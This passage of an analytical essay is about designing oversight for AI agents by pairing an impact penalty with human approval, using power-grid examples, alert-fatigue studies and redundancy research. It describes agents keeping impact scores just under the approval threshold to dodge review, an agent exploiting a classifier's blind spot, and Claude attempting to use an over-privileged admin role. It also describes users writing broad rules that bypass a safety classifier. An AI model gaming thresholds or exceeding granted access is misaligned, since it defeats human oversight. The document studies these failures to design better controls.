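| 0.1 | 368 | 7.4 | 5.8 |

Lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.1 multiplies both total requests and harmful requests by about 7. Harmful approvals rise by a factor of about 58 because the approver also lets through 79 percent of harmful requests instead of 10 percent.

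A designer who judged λ by task performance would see only an improvement from lowering it. If the approver agrees to everything, reducing λ from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the agent's average earnings per task, before the penalty, from 1.65 to 2.73.

The factor of 58 depends heavily on the approver being accurate when fresh. Anthropic's testers caught 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent later. With those rates in place of 90 and 10 percent, harmful approvals rise from 0.8 to 6.9, or about eightfold, and nearly all of the increase comes from the larger number of requests. An approver who misses most harmful requests from the start has little accuracy to lose, so a strong penalty helps mainly by reducing the number of harmful requests that arrive.

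### What happened when hospitals changed the load

Hospitals have tested what happens when the number of interruptions changes. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, the hospital's software can show an alert, and the doctor either cancels one of the drugs or overrides the warning. This reverses the roles in a hybrid, because the person proposes the action and the software flags it. But the doctor still has to work out which of many interruptions deserve attention.

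Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied a Boston hospital that replaced its own records system with a commercial one in 2015. The old system showed about 2 drug interaction alerts per 100 drug orders, and the new one showed about 11. Doctors acted on 29.3 percent of medium-severity alerts in the old system and 7.5 percent in the new one. For the most severe alerts, the rate fell from 100 percent to 8.4 percent, although the old system had blocked doctors from prescribing those combinations.

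Doctors also became less responsive to identical warnings. They had acted on 31.7 percent of the alerts about taking the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, and this fell to 17.9 percent under the new system. The new system may have deserved less attention because it warned about more trivial interactions, but that can't fully explain the decline.

The hospital then turned off the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. The acceptance rate for the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1 to 12.7 percent, though attention should have largely recovered if volume had been the main problem. Wright and colleagues think the design of the new system probably mattered more than fatigue. It showed alerts in a batch when the doctor was about to sign the order, treated all severity levels much the same, and let the doctor dismiss the whole batch with one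 click. They also suggest that doctors may stop trusting a system after too many poor warnings, and that later cuts may not restore their trust.

The load model leaves this out because its approver starts every day fresh. If trust recovers slowly, a designer who starts with a low λ and raises it once the approver is overwhelmed will do worse than one who starts high. This is another reason to be cautious about lowering λ until the agent does something useful.

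A hospital in Baltimore made a change much like raising τ when it stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. Among orders that triggered just one alert, interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that staff accepted rose from 2.1 to 3.9 percent. But the number they accepted fell from 398 to 175, and they would probably have acted on some of the hidden alerts. Staff also paid no more attention to other kinds of warning, such as those about duplicate prescriptions.

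Sorting the alerts by severity seems to help more than removing some of them. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for interactions. One displayed alerts differently by severity and blocked the worst combinations, while the other showed all alerts the same way. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors complied with 29 percent at the first center and 10 percent at the second.

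For the most severe alerts, the acceptance rates were 100 and 34 percent, but the 100 percent resulted from the block, so it isn't evidence of attention. Moderately severe alerts allow a fairer comparison because doctors at both centers could override them, and the rates for those were 29 and 10 percent. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on what appear to be the same data, attributes this difference to fewer interruptions. The two centers may also have differed in other ways, and none of these studies shows how often overriding an alert was the right decision.

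Labelling an alert as severe doesn't guarantee that people will heed it either. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Nearly half of those alerts were about one combination of two types of blood thinner, and the software didn't take the patient's test results into account. A hybrid could fail in the same way if one routine action, such as taking a large power line out of service for inspection, kept scoring above τ. The designer would do better to correct the score for that action than to raise τ for every action.

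### When harmful requests are rare

The load model keeps the harmful share of requests at 2 percent whatever λ is, but a stronger penalty would probably lower it. With λ at 0.1, the agent proposes large actions even for tasks worth just over 1, and at 0.3 it proposes them only for tasks worth more than 3. Large actions that achieve little are the ones an approver should most often refuse, so the requests that remain without them should be better.

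People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a gun in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage test in which researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the share of targets that people missed quadrupled.

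Although people missed four times the share of targets, there were only a fiftieth as many targets, so the number missed fell to about a twelfth of what it had been. By that standard a strong penalty is well worth having, even though each remaining harmful request is more likely to get through.

The comparison looks worse for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that detection fell with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time and 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

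At those averages, an item in 1 percent of 10,000 bags appears 100 times, and players miss it about 8 times. An item in 0.1 percent of the bags appears 10 times, and players miss it about 7 times, so making the item ten times rarer barely reduces the number that get through. Players also had less practice with the rare items, which may have made them harder to recognize, so rarity might not account for the whole difference in miss rates.

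The same could happen in the load model. With λ at 0.3, the approver sees 50 requests a day, one of them harmful, and has a 10 percent chance of missing it. Suppose the better mix cuts the harmful share to 0.5 percent, or one harmful request every four days. If rarity also raised the miss rate to 40 percent, harmful approvals would stay at 0.1 a day despite the better mix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* suggests that this miss rate is realistic, giving 40 percent for untrained people when targets are present 10 percent of the time or less.

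Expertise only partly protects against missing rare cases. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarizes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which expert readers missed 30 percent of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers in a set of scans where cancer was common.

The right remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due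 to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses to drifting attention instead. Breaks might help approvers whose attention drifts, but they would do less for those who have learned to expect that every request is fine.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each search whether they had been right. Approvers often get similar feedback. For example, a grid operator who approves a harmless switching operation sees the grid keep running, and after a few hundred such approvals comes to believe that saying yes is safe.

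Some evidence points the other way. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, which Caruso and colleagues describe, people sorted items into categories one at a time without learning whether they were right. When one category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items. An approver who never learns how requests turned out might begin to see harm in innocent ones. Judging a written request is arguably closer to sorting than to searching a picture, and nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger in people who approve an agent's actions.

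One remedy is to plant extra targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. Mixing 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary displays, or adding a block of 50 displays, half of them with a target, helped the students find more of the real targets with few false alarms. In earlier studies, video recording and forced delays had failed to remove the effect.

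In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. Canaries might therefore keep approvers alert mainly to the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant. At Becker and colleagues' ratio, an approver with 50 real requests a day would also get ten canaries.

### Why a penalty doesn't make the gate unnecessary

If a strong penalty makes harmful requests very rare, a designer might wonder whether anyone still needs to check them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early test of this, with agents learning to play three Atari games. The researchers classed certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized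 the agent for attempting it. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over.

The study compared these agents with others that received the penalty but could still take the catastrophic action. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents that were blocked from taking it caused no catastrophes. The agents with only a penalty caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they did not stop completely in any of the three games.

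In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because it forgot what it had learned. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it was no longer penalized there, and later learning gradually overwrote the lesson. Its probability of choosing the catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. The attempts stopped when the agent no longer learned and its choices were no longer random. An agent that keeps learning on the job could lose its caution in the same way, so a long run without harmful requests is poor evidence that the approval gate can be removed.

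Road Runner was harder. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, and these deaths counted as catastrophes. The first version of the classifier worked for 16 million frames, until the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where the classifier missed the danger. Correcting mistakes in the classifier's training data took 20 minutes and cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. An agent without oversight died at a rate of 0.005 per frame.

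The comparison had no agents that faced a gate but no penalty, so it shows how much a gate adds to a penalty but not the reverse. The penalty also applied only to actions a person had labeled catastrophic, which is a much easier target than impact in general.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

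In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation and one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the 120 catastrophic examples the classifier needed would take about four hours. After the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

The low-prevalence problem also arises when the learner is a machine. A penalty that works well removes the bad requests that a classifier or a new approver would learn from. A designer could get around this by collecting bad proposals in a simulator while λ is still low and using them for training before the agent acts outside the simulator.

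### When the penalty is too strong

In the load model, raising λ to 0.5 reduces approval requests to seven a day. At λ = 1, the agent requests approval for one task in 22,000. This lightens the approver's workload, but the agent also stops proposing large actions that people would want.

This effect is harsher than it looks in the model, where the agent can always do a smaller version of a task. Some actions work only at full scale. For example, cutting off only half the load needed to save a power grid may not save it. Suppose a task with a value of 4 is possible only at an impact of 20, where it earns about 12.2 points before the penalty. With λ at 0.3, the penalty is 6 points and the agent proposes the action. Once λ passes about 0.61, the penalty exceeds what the action earns, so the agent does nothing and the approver never learns that the action was an option.

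A designer who adjusts λ in response to approvers' complaints will tend to set it too high, because approvers can report getting too many requests but can't easily report a request that never came. One way to detect an excessive λ would be to compare the agent's choices with those of skilled people in past emergencies.

### Incentives near the threshold

The analysis so far assumes that the agent loses nothing by asking for approval. In practice a request takes time, and a designer may also penalize requests to protect the approver. Even a tiny loss from asking changes what the agent does near τ.

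With λ at 0.1 and a charge of 0.02 points per request, the agent stops at an impact of 9 on a task with a value of 1.2. Without the charge, it would go to 11, but stopping at 9 loses only 0.019 points and saves the 0.02. It does the same for every task with a value between 1 and about 1.21, so about 69 of the day's 368 requests disappear and those actions go ahead at an impact of exactly 9.

The approver now has 299 requests and approves 4.6 harmful ones instead of 5.8. But if 2 percent of the 69 actions are also harmful, another 1.4 harmful actions go ahead without review. The total rises slightly to 6.0, so the charge makes the approver's record look better without making anyone safer. An auditor could spot this by plotting the impact scores, since a cluster of actions just below the threshold suggests that the agent is keeping its scores low to avoid asking for approval.

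Approval can also make asking too attractive if it waives the penalty. The load model instead keeps the penalty in place after the approver says yes, which is one of the three rules discussed earlier. With v at 1 and λ at 0.3, the best plan the agent can carry out without asking has an impact of 2.3 and is worth 0.50 points after the penalty. If the approver waives the penalty, a plan with an impact of 10 is worth 2.40 points, and one with an impact of 100 is worth 4.62.

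The same is true of every task, however minor, so all 1,000 would become requests. The approver who tires would let through about 17 harmful requests a day. Moving the baseline to the approved state creates the same incentive, because the approved plan again carries no penalty.

Penalizing each approval request would help here. If no plan could exceed an impact of 10, a penalty of about 3 points per request would bring the load back to 50 requests a day. That is 150 times the request penalty that caused trouble in the previous example, so the right size depends on what happens to the impact penalty after approval. Without a cap on plan size, the agent could still offset the request penalty by requesting approval for a larger plan.

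### Training an agent to ask selectively

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent and its overseer as players in a game that includes a penalty for asking. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The overseer can change the action only if the agent chose to ask and the overseer chose to oversee. Both receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and for overseeing.

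The paper's main theorem describes when people can safely let such an agent ask less often. It splits each player's value into a part that both share and a private part that the player's own choices don't affect. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the shared part must have gone up, so the human gains too unless the human's private part falls by more.

The theorem rules that out by assuming that the private part of the human's reward never falls when the agent stops asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption, which roughly means that being asked is never a benefit in itself. Requests are usually a nuisance, but an operator who stays in practice by answering them does benefit. Suppose the shared value rises by 1 point when the agent stops asking, but the operator loses 3 points from lack of practice. The agent is better off and the operator is 2 points worse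 off overall. If a hybrid's designers worry about operators losing their skills, they have to include the value of practice in the shared reward.

If both players have exactly the same reward, there is no private part and the assumption holds. If their rewards differ by a small private amount, up to κ per step for each player, a weaker guarantee limits the human's loss to 4κ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, the limit is 40 points, close to the 50-point penalty for an unsafe action in the paper's first experiment.

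In that experiment, an agent learned a route to a goal in a gridworld, and the researchers then put lava across the route in three places. The overseer could recognize lava but did not know where the goal was, so it picked a safe move at random. During training, unsafe moves fell from about 15 percent to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asked and the overseer stepped in fell from about half to 28.2 percent. This is a good result for such a limited overseer, but a person with other work to do could not answer questions about more than a quarter of an agent's steps.

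The second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks with gaps in the instructions. In one, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when the access should end. Asking and overseeing each deducted 3 points. On that task, asking only at the two risky steps earned about 21 points on average, never asking lost 32 and always asking lost 18.

Two language models learned the roles of agent and overseer separately. Over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. The rate for safe steps ranged from 0 to 19.3 percent between runs, and a rate near the top of that range would produce many needless requests on a long task.

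These results show that penalizing requests for approval can train an agent to ask selectively, at least when the risk is visible in the description of each step. They show much less about overload, because the overseer was a language model that never tired, its intervention always prevented the violation, and every request carried the same penalty.

With a human approver, the penalty for each approval request should rise during the day. In the load model, each of the first 50 requests adds 0.002 harmful approvals on average, and each later one adds 0.018. A fixed penalty would therefore be too high in the morning or too low in the afternoon. The danger of a rising penalty is that it gives the agent more reason to keep actions just below τ when the approver is already tired.

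### Fitting the threshold to the approver's time

A designer can also start from the number of requests an approver can handle and work backward. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots that learn from a human supervisor. The designer sets how often the robot may call for help. The robot calls when a situation looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, and the method adjusts both thresholds using the robot's recent experience. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extends the approach to many robots that share a few supervisors, and ranks the robots by how badly they need help.

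The load model makes the calculation easy. For any threshold, the agent asks when v is above λ(1 + τ). To get 50 requests from 1,000 tasks, the designer needs

λ(1 + τ) = ln(1,000/50) ≈ 3

Many combinations of λ and τ satisfy this, and each gives the approver the same amount of work.

| λ | τ | Requests per day | Average earnings per task before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 1.17 |
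| 0.3 | 9 | 50 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 50 | 2.73 |

In the last row, the agent now takes 318 actions a day with impacts between 9 and 29 that nobody reviews. If 2 percent of those are harmful, about 6.4 harmful actions go ahead unseen, and the fresh approver lets through another 0.1. That total of 6.5 is worse than the 5.8 let through by the exhausted approver, who stopped one harmful request in ten, even though the last row looks best on earnings and workload.

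A budget therefore protects only the approver from a weak penalty. It also makes the weak penalty harder to notice, because most organizations would discover that λ was too low when they saw too many requests. A designer who sets τ from a budget should first decide how large an unreviewed action people can tolerate. If the budget would push τ above that level, the designer has to either raise λ or hire more approvers.

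Budgets also work badly on unusual days. A threshold that always selects the top 5 percent of actions produces the same 50 requests whether none of them matters or 200 actions need review. A fixed τ would send all 200 for review. For a power grid, it would make sense to choose τ based on ordinary days, keep it fixed when requests increase, and have a second operator on call.

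## Whether each layer catches what the other misses

A second operator on call can help only with requests that reach the control room, and some harmful actions never reach it. Two controls are much more useful if they fail on different actions and if somebody sees the actions that the penalty lets through.

### Four kinds of harmful action

Suppose τ is 100 megawatts of disconnected load, λ is 1, and the agent can show an operator any action it is considering. Harmful actions on the grid then fall into four groups.

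| Would the penalty stop it? | Would an operator stop it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Blacking out Akron to spare a transformer a little wear |
| Yes | No | Cutting off a 40-megawatt neighborhood for the same reason, when the request is one of hundreds that day |
| No | Yes | Disconnecting a hospital that uses 3 megawatts, to finish a repair worth 5 points |
| No | No | Running a line under heavy load for weeks above trees that nobody has trimmed |

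Sparing the transformer earns one point, so the penalty rules out a blackout of either Akron or the neighborhood. Any operator would refuse to black out Akron, but a tired one might approve the neighborhood blackout without reading the request.

The penalty for disconnecting the hospital is only 3 points, so the agent still gains 2 points overall. The formula gives a hospital the same penalty as a shopping mall that uses the same amount of power, but an operator who read the word "hospital" would refuse the disconnection.

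Neither control catches the overloaded line. The impact penalty is zero because no customer loses power when the agent loads the line, and the operator's screen shows the line within its rated limit. The current slowly heats the line until it sags into a tree, as lines in northern Ohio did in 2003.

### The routing problem

The operator would have refused the action and saved the hospital, but in a strict hybrid only the impact score can trigger a request for approval. Three megawatts is far below τ, so the low score that makes the penalty too weak also means the operator is never asked.

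The approver can therefore correct the impact measure only when it scores an action too high. If a routine job scores 150 by mistake, the approver loses a minute reviewing and approving it, but a disastrous action that scores 3 goes ahead without review.

Engineers have a similar problem with backup systems. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that a backup is useful only if something detects the original failure and activates it. That detector can also fail, and a backup for it would need its own detector. He quotes a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration which concluded that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". The impact score in a hybrid is one of these mechanisms, because it determines which actions go to a human for approval.

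Claude Code has had a version of this problem. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Claude Code applies these rules before its automatic classifier checks a command, so a broad rule written to avoid prompts would also have let commands bypass the classifier. For this reason, auto mode now ignores the broadest rules.

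### Counting joint misses

When both controls do examine an action, the chance that neither stops it depends on how often each one fails and on how much their failures overlap. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a formula for this in their study of breast X-rays that a person reads with the help of a detection program:

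P(joint miss) = m₁ · m₂ + cov(m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average miss rates of the two controls. Their product is the joint miss rate if the controls fail independently. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one control tend to be hard for the other, and negative if each does well where the other does badly.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the optimistic case that a person and an AI with only weakly related errors can be much safer together than either is alone. In its example, the person spots 80 percent of hazards and the AI spots 70 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss 6 percent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). But with the same catch rates, the share both miss could be anywhere from zero, if their misses never overlap, to 20 percent, if the AI misses every hazard the person misses.

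The penalty and the operator can miss the same actions even when neither influences the other. Suppose that nine in ten harmful actions are of a familiar kind, and that the penalty misses 5 percent of these and the operator 10 percent. The rest are unfamiliar, and each control misses 80 percent of them. Overall, the penalty misses 12.5 percent of harmful actions and the operator misses 17 percent. Multiplying these two rates gives a joint miss rate of about 2 percent, but the true rate is just under 7 percent, and nearly all of the joint misses are unfamiliar actions.

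Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provides the counts needed to apply the formula.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11.0 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 9.5 percent, or about 100 commands. Both missed 110, so the covariance between their misses is about 0.9 percentage points.

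That looks close to independence, but the testers missed so much that the number could not have gone above 116. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5 percent of those it allowed, so they did worst where they were most needed. Their refusals raised the total caught from 937 to 943, a gain of 0.6 percentage points.

The total of 943 is also right only if either control can block a command. In a strict hybrid, an action with a high score only goes to a person, who can then approve it.

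| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 |
| Classifier alone | 937 |
| Either one can block | 943 |
| Classifier flags, tester decides | 137 |

If the testers made the final decision, the 116 commands that the classifier missed would have run without a request for approval, and the testers would have approved 800 of the other 937. A real hybrid should do better, because people who saw only flagged commands would see dangerous ones far more often and would probably grow more suspicious, and a penalty would discourage the agent from proposing some of them. Still, the same two controls stop either 943 commands or 137, depending on how the designer connects them.

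The experiment gives only indirect evidence about a hybrid. A classifier that checks the same things as a person, such as whether a command fits what the user wanted, may share more of that person's errors than an impact formula would. The classifier and the testers also judged the same commands side by side, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they know an automated control has already acted.

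Many testers may also have seen the same command, in which case the 1,053 trials weren't independent. If they were independent, a gap as large as the one between 5 and 15 percent would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. But with ten commands in rotation, a single one that the classifier always allowed could account for nearly all of its 116 misses, and the 5 percent would then mostly reflect how people reacted to that one command.

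### Shared causes of error

In a hybrid, the most obvious shared cause of error is the agent's model of the world. The agent uses it to produce both the impact score and the description that the operator reads. If the model leaves out the trees under a power line, neither the score nor the request will reflect the danger, and an operator who checks the request carefully will still find it consistent.

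*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in a comparison of two public catalogs of objects in orbit. The software counted each type of discrepancy twice, once in Python and once through database queries, and would have reported an error if the counts differed. All seven pairs of counts agreed, but three were wrong. In the worst case, both methods counted 932 objects that one catalog listed as in orbit and the other as gone, when the correct figure was about 220. Both methods relied on the same list of status codes, which had the wrong meanings for some of the codes.

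Rovai then asked language models to write an independent check of that count. Of 75 attempts, 72 reproduced the wrong number. Even with the correct definitions in the prompt, 29 of 30 attempts still got it wrong. This result covers only one piece of software and one kind of mistake, but it is a reason for caution about having a second AI model summarize requests for the approver. If that model starts from the agent's account, it may repeat the agent's error in clearer language.

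Two controls can fail together even when they have no parts in common. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers working separately wrote the same missile-defense program. They had coding agents write 48 versions. Two or more versions failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

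The designer of an impact measure and the operator who approves actions could share a misunderstanding. If a company's manual prohibits "disrupting customers" without defining it, both might assume that a brief drop in voltage doesn't count, even though it can halt a factory.

A second control can still help despite overlap. When Ron and colleagues had three versions vote on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But voting needs several complete answers to the same question, and a strict hybrid often gets only one.

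Slow and unfamiliar effects are especially likely to get past both controls. A simulation of the next hour shows nothing wrong with the overloaded line, and the operator's shift ends before it sags. An effect nobody has imagined is missing from both the penalty formula and the operator's training. Downer describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. A fifth engine would not have helped, because it would have taken in the same ash. The industry had considered losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

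The agent can also influence its approver. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists manipulation by a model's outputs among the predictable ways human oversight fails. It also argues that AI systems are more likely than human employees to all make the same mistake at once. For example, copies of one agent in ten control centers would all underrate the hospital, while ten human operators probably wouldn't all disconnect a hospital on the same day.

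### How an added safeguard can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials came under pressure to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Passages reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* give three reasons: common errors, shirking and overcompensation (taking more risks because a safeguard exists).

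Common errors arise because an added part can disable the others. Downer imagines an aircraft engine that fails on one flight in ten. One in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, which can otherwise fly on a single engine. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8 percent per flight. With four, the engines are very unlikely to all fail, but an explosion is about twice as likely, so the chance of disaster rises to 3.9 percent.

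In a hybrid, the equivalent of the explosion is an approval that cancels the penalty. The penalty alone would have stopped the agent from blacking out Akron to protect a transformer, but if an operator can waive it, one careless approval is enough to cause the blackout. Likewise, the 800 commands that the classifier blocked and the testers approved would have run if approval had overridden the classifier.

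Shirking happens when people do less because they expect others to do the work. Guards, unlike spare engines, can shirk because they know about one another. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people took part in reviews. A grid operator might similarly skim a request, expecting the penalty to have already weeded out bad ideas.

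Sagan's example of overcompensation is the 1986 Challenger disaster. Managers at the company that made the shuttle's rocket boosters initially wanted to postpone the launch because cold weather might affect a rubber seal. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind it, but the cold affected both seals. The designer of a hybrid would make the same mistake by reducing λ because an operator reviews the large actions.

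Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors and writing down long passwords. Coders who switch off approval prompts to finish a project do much the same.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these arguments are a warning and don't show that more guards would do harm. The result depends on how strong the effects are, and nobody had public data on that. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards would provide no protection. Bunn showed that if each extra guard instead reduced the others' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current value, total protection would climb to nearly 100 percent and stay there over a wide range of guard numbers.

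Even with Sagan's figures, adding a second guard helps. Two guards who are each 60 percent effective would stop 84 percent of attacks if they failed independently, compared with 75 percent for one guard alone. Each guard's effectiveness would have to fall below 50 percent before the pair did worse.

When one control is far better than the other, a much smaller decline in the better one is enough to cancel what the other adds. Anthropic's testers added 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate. If Anthropic had relied on the testers and let the classifier's own rate slip from 89.0 to 88.3 percent, the two together would have done slightly worse than the original classifier alone. A drop that small would be very hard to notice.

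*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security force to see what follows from Sagan's assumptions. Shared errors could make security decline as the force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. An earlier version of the paper also reported that overcompensation didn't cause this decline by itself but left the system more exposed to shared errors. The simulation can't confirm that real guards or approvers behave this way, but it suggests that a hybrid's designer should deal with shared errors first, because they turn the other two problems into failures.

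### What each control adds

The hybrid is attractive mainly because an approver can judge an action's purpose. An impact penalty that counts disconnected megawatts is the same whether the agent cuts power to save the grid or to test a switch, but an operator can see that only saving the grid justifies a blackout.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect people and machines to make different mistakes: they learn in different ways, from different material and for different purposes. It cites research on altered images that reliably fool image classifiers but affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then much less. But the paper also says that whether a particular person's errors are independent of a particular machine's has to be measured, and that a badly organized review can easily destroy the independence. An operator with only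 four minutes to answer may be rushed enough, like those viewers, to share some of the machine's errors.

The approver's advantage also depends on the request, because people can judge an action's purpose only if the request states it accurately. Even with the most informative screen, people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. A second automated control can sometimes check an action against its purpose, which an impact penalty can't do. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond what the person had asked for.

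The penalty covers actions nobody has time to review. It applies to all 500 of a grid agent's daily adjustments, at any hour. It protects well against harm that the formula measures, such as cutting off the 40-megawatt neighborhood, but gives little protection against harm the formula misses, such as cutting off the hospital or sending an email to the wrong person.

A third argument for the hybrid comes from a 2018 online debate about attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. A defender of the method argued that people could still shut down a penalized agent after a serious mistake, because resisting shutdown would incur a further penalty. People could then repair the damage themselves, which would be less risky than leaving it to the agent, since the predictions that led to the mistake would probably still be faulty.

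A critic replied that people might take a long time to understand what had happened, and that the agent would meanwhile have no reason to put things right. The critic added that the problem doesn't always come from the agent's predictions. For example, if an earthquake cut off the engineers who supervise the agent, it might be better for the agent to deal with the consequences than to do nothing about them.

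On the grid, the defender's argument works for mistakes that unfold slowly. If the agent opens the wrong line and the remaining lines can carry the load, an operator can switch the agent off and close the line again. Switching it off would have helped little in the last minutes before the 2003 blackout. The argument also requires the agent to plan far enough ahead, as the off-switch test in the gridworlds showed, and the operator to watch the grid itself, because an action that scores below τ doesn't trigger a request for approval.

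### Auditing actions below the threshold

To learn which actions the measure scores too low, people have to look at some that it scored as safe. The simplest way is to audit a random sample. If a share f of the low-scoring actions is harmful and an auditor recognizes a share c of the harmful ones, the chance of finding at least one in n audits is

1 − (1 − f · c)ⁿ

Suppose 1 percent of the low-scoring actions are harmful. An auditor who recognizes every harmful action needs about 300 audits for a 95 percent chance of finding one, which takes about a month at ten a day. An auditor who recognizes only 13.6 percent of them, like Anthropic's testers, needs about 2,200 audits, or more than seven months.

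Random audits are nearly useless against very rare harm. If one low-scoring action in 10,000 is harmful, even a perfect auditor needs about 30,000 audits to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take eight years at about ten audits a day.

An audit usually comes too late to prevent the action it examines, but it can be used to correct the impact measure. If an auditor finds that the agent disconnected a hospital for a 3-point penalty, the designer can raise the penalty for disconnecting any hospital.

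Most randomly chosen actions on a grid would be trivial adjustments, so it makes sense to audit a few actions of every type and more of any new type. Auditors should also check actions that score just below τ, because an agent that avoids asking for approval would leave a cluster there. But they shouldn't check only those, because the actions whose impact is most underestimated may score close to zero.

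The amount of human review a system needs can depend on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. A likely explanation is that one system was better at identifying which of its answers needed checking. Similarly, the impact measure in a hybrid could score well on average and still be a poor guide to which actions need human approval.

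Auditors have a large advantage over approvers because they can see what happened, while an approver reads a prediction from the agent's model. A month later, an auditor can check line temperatures, repair records and customer complaints, none of which depend on that model. Such an audit is probably the best chance of discovering the overloaded line before it touches a tree.

Auditors can still misread what they see. Rovai corrected the count of 932 to 261 after reading the catalog's documentation, but 42 of those 261 were also mistakes. An earlier table had shown most of them, and Rovai had taken it as confirmation. A later check against each object's full history revealed the problem. An audit is more likely to find errors if the auditor writes down beforehand what they would look like.

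### Making the errors more independent

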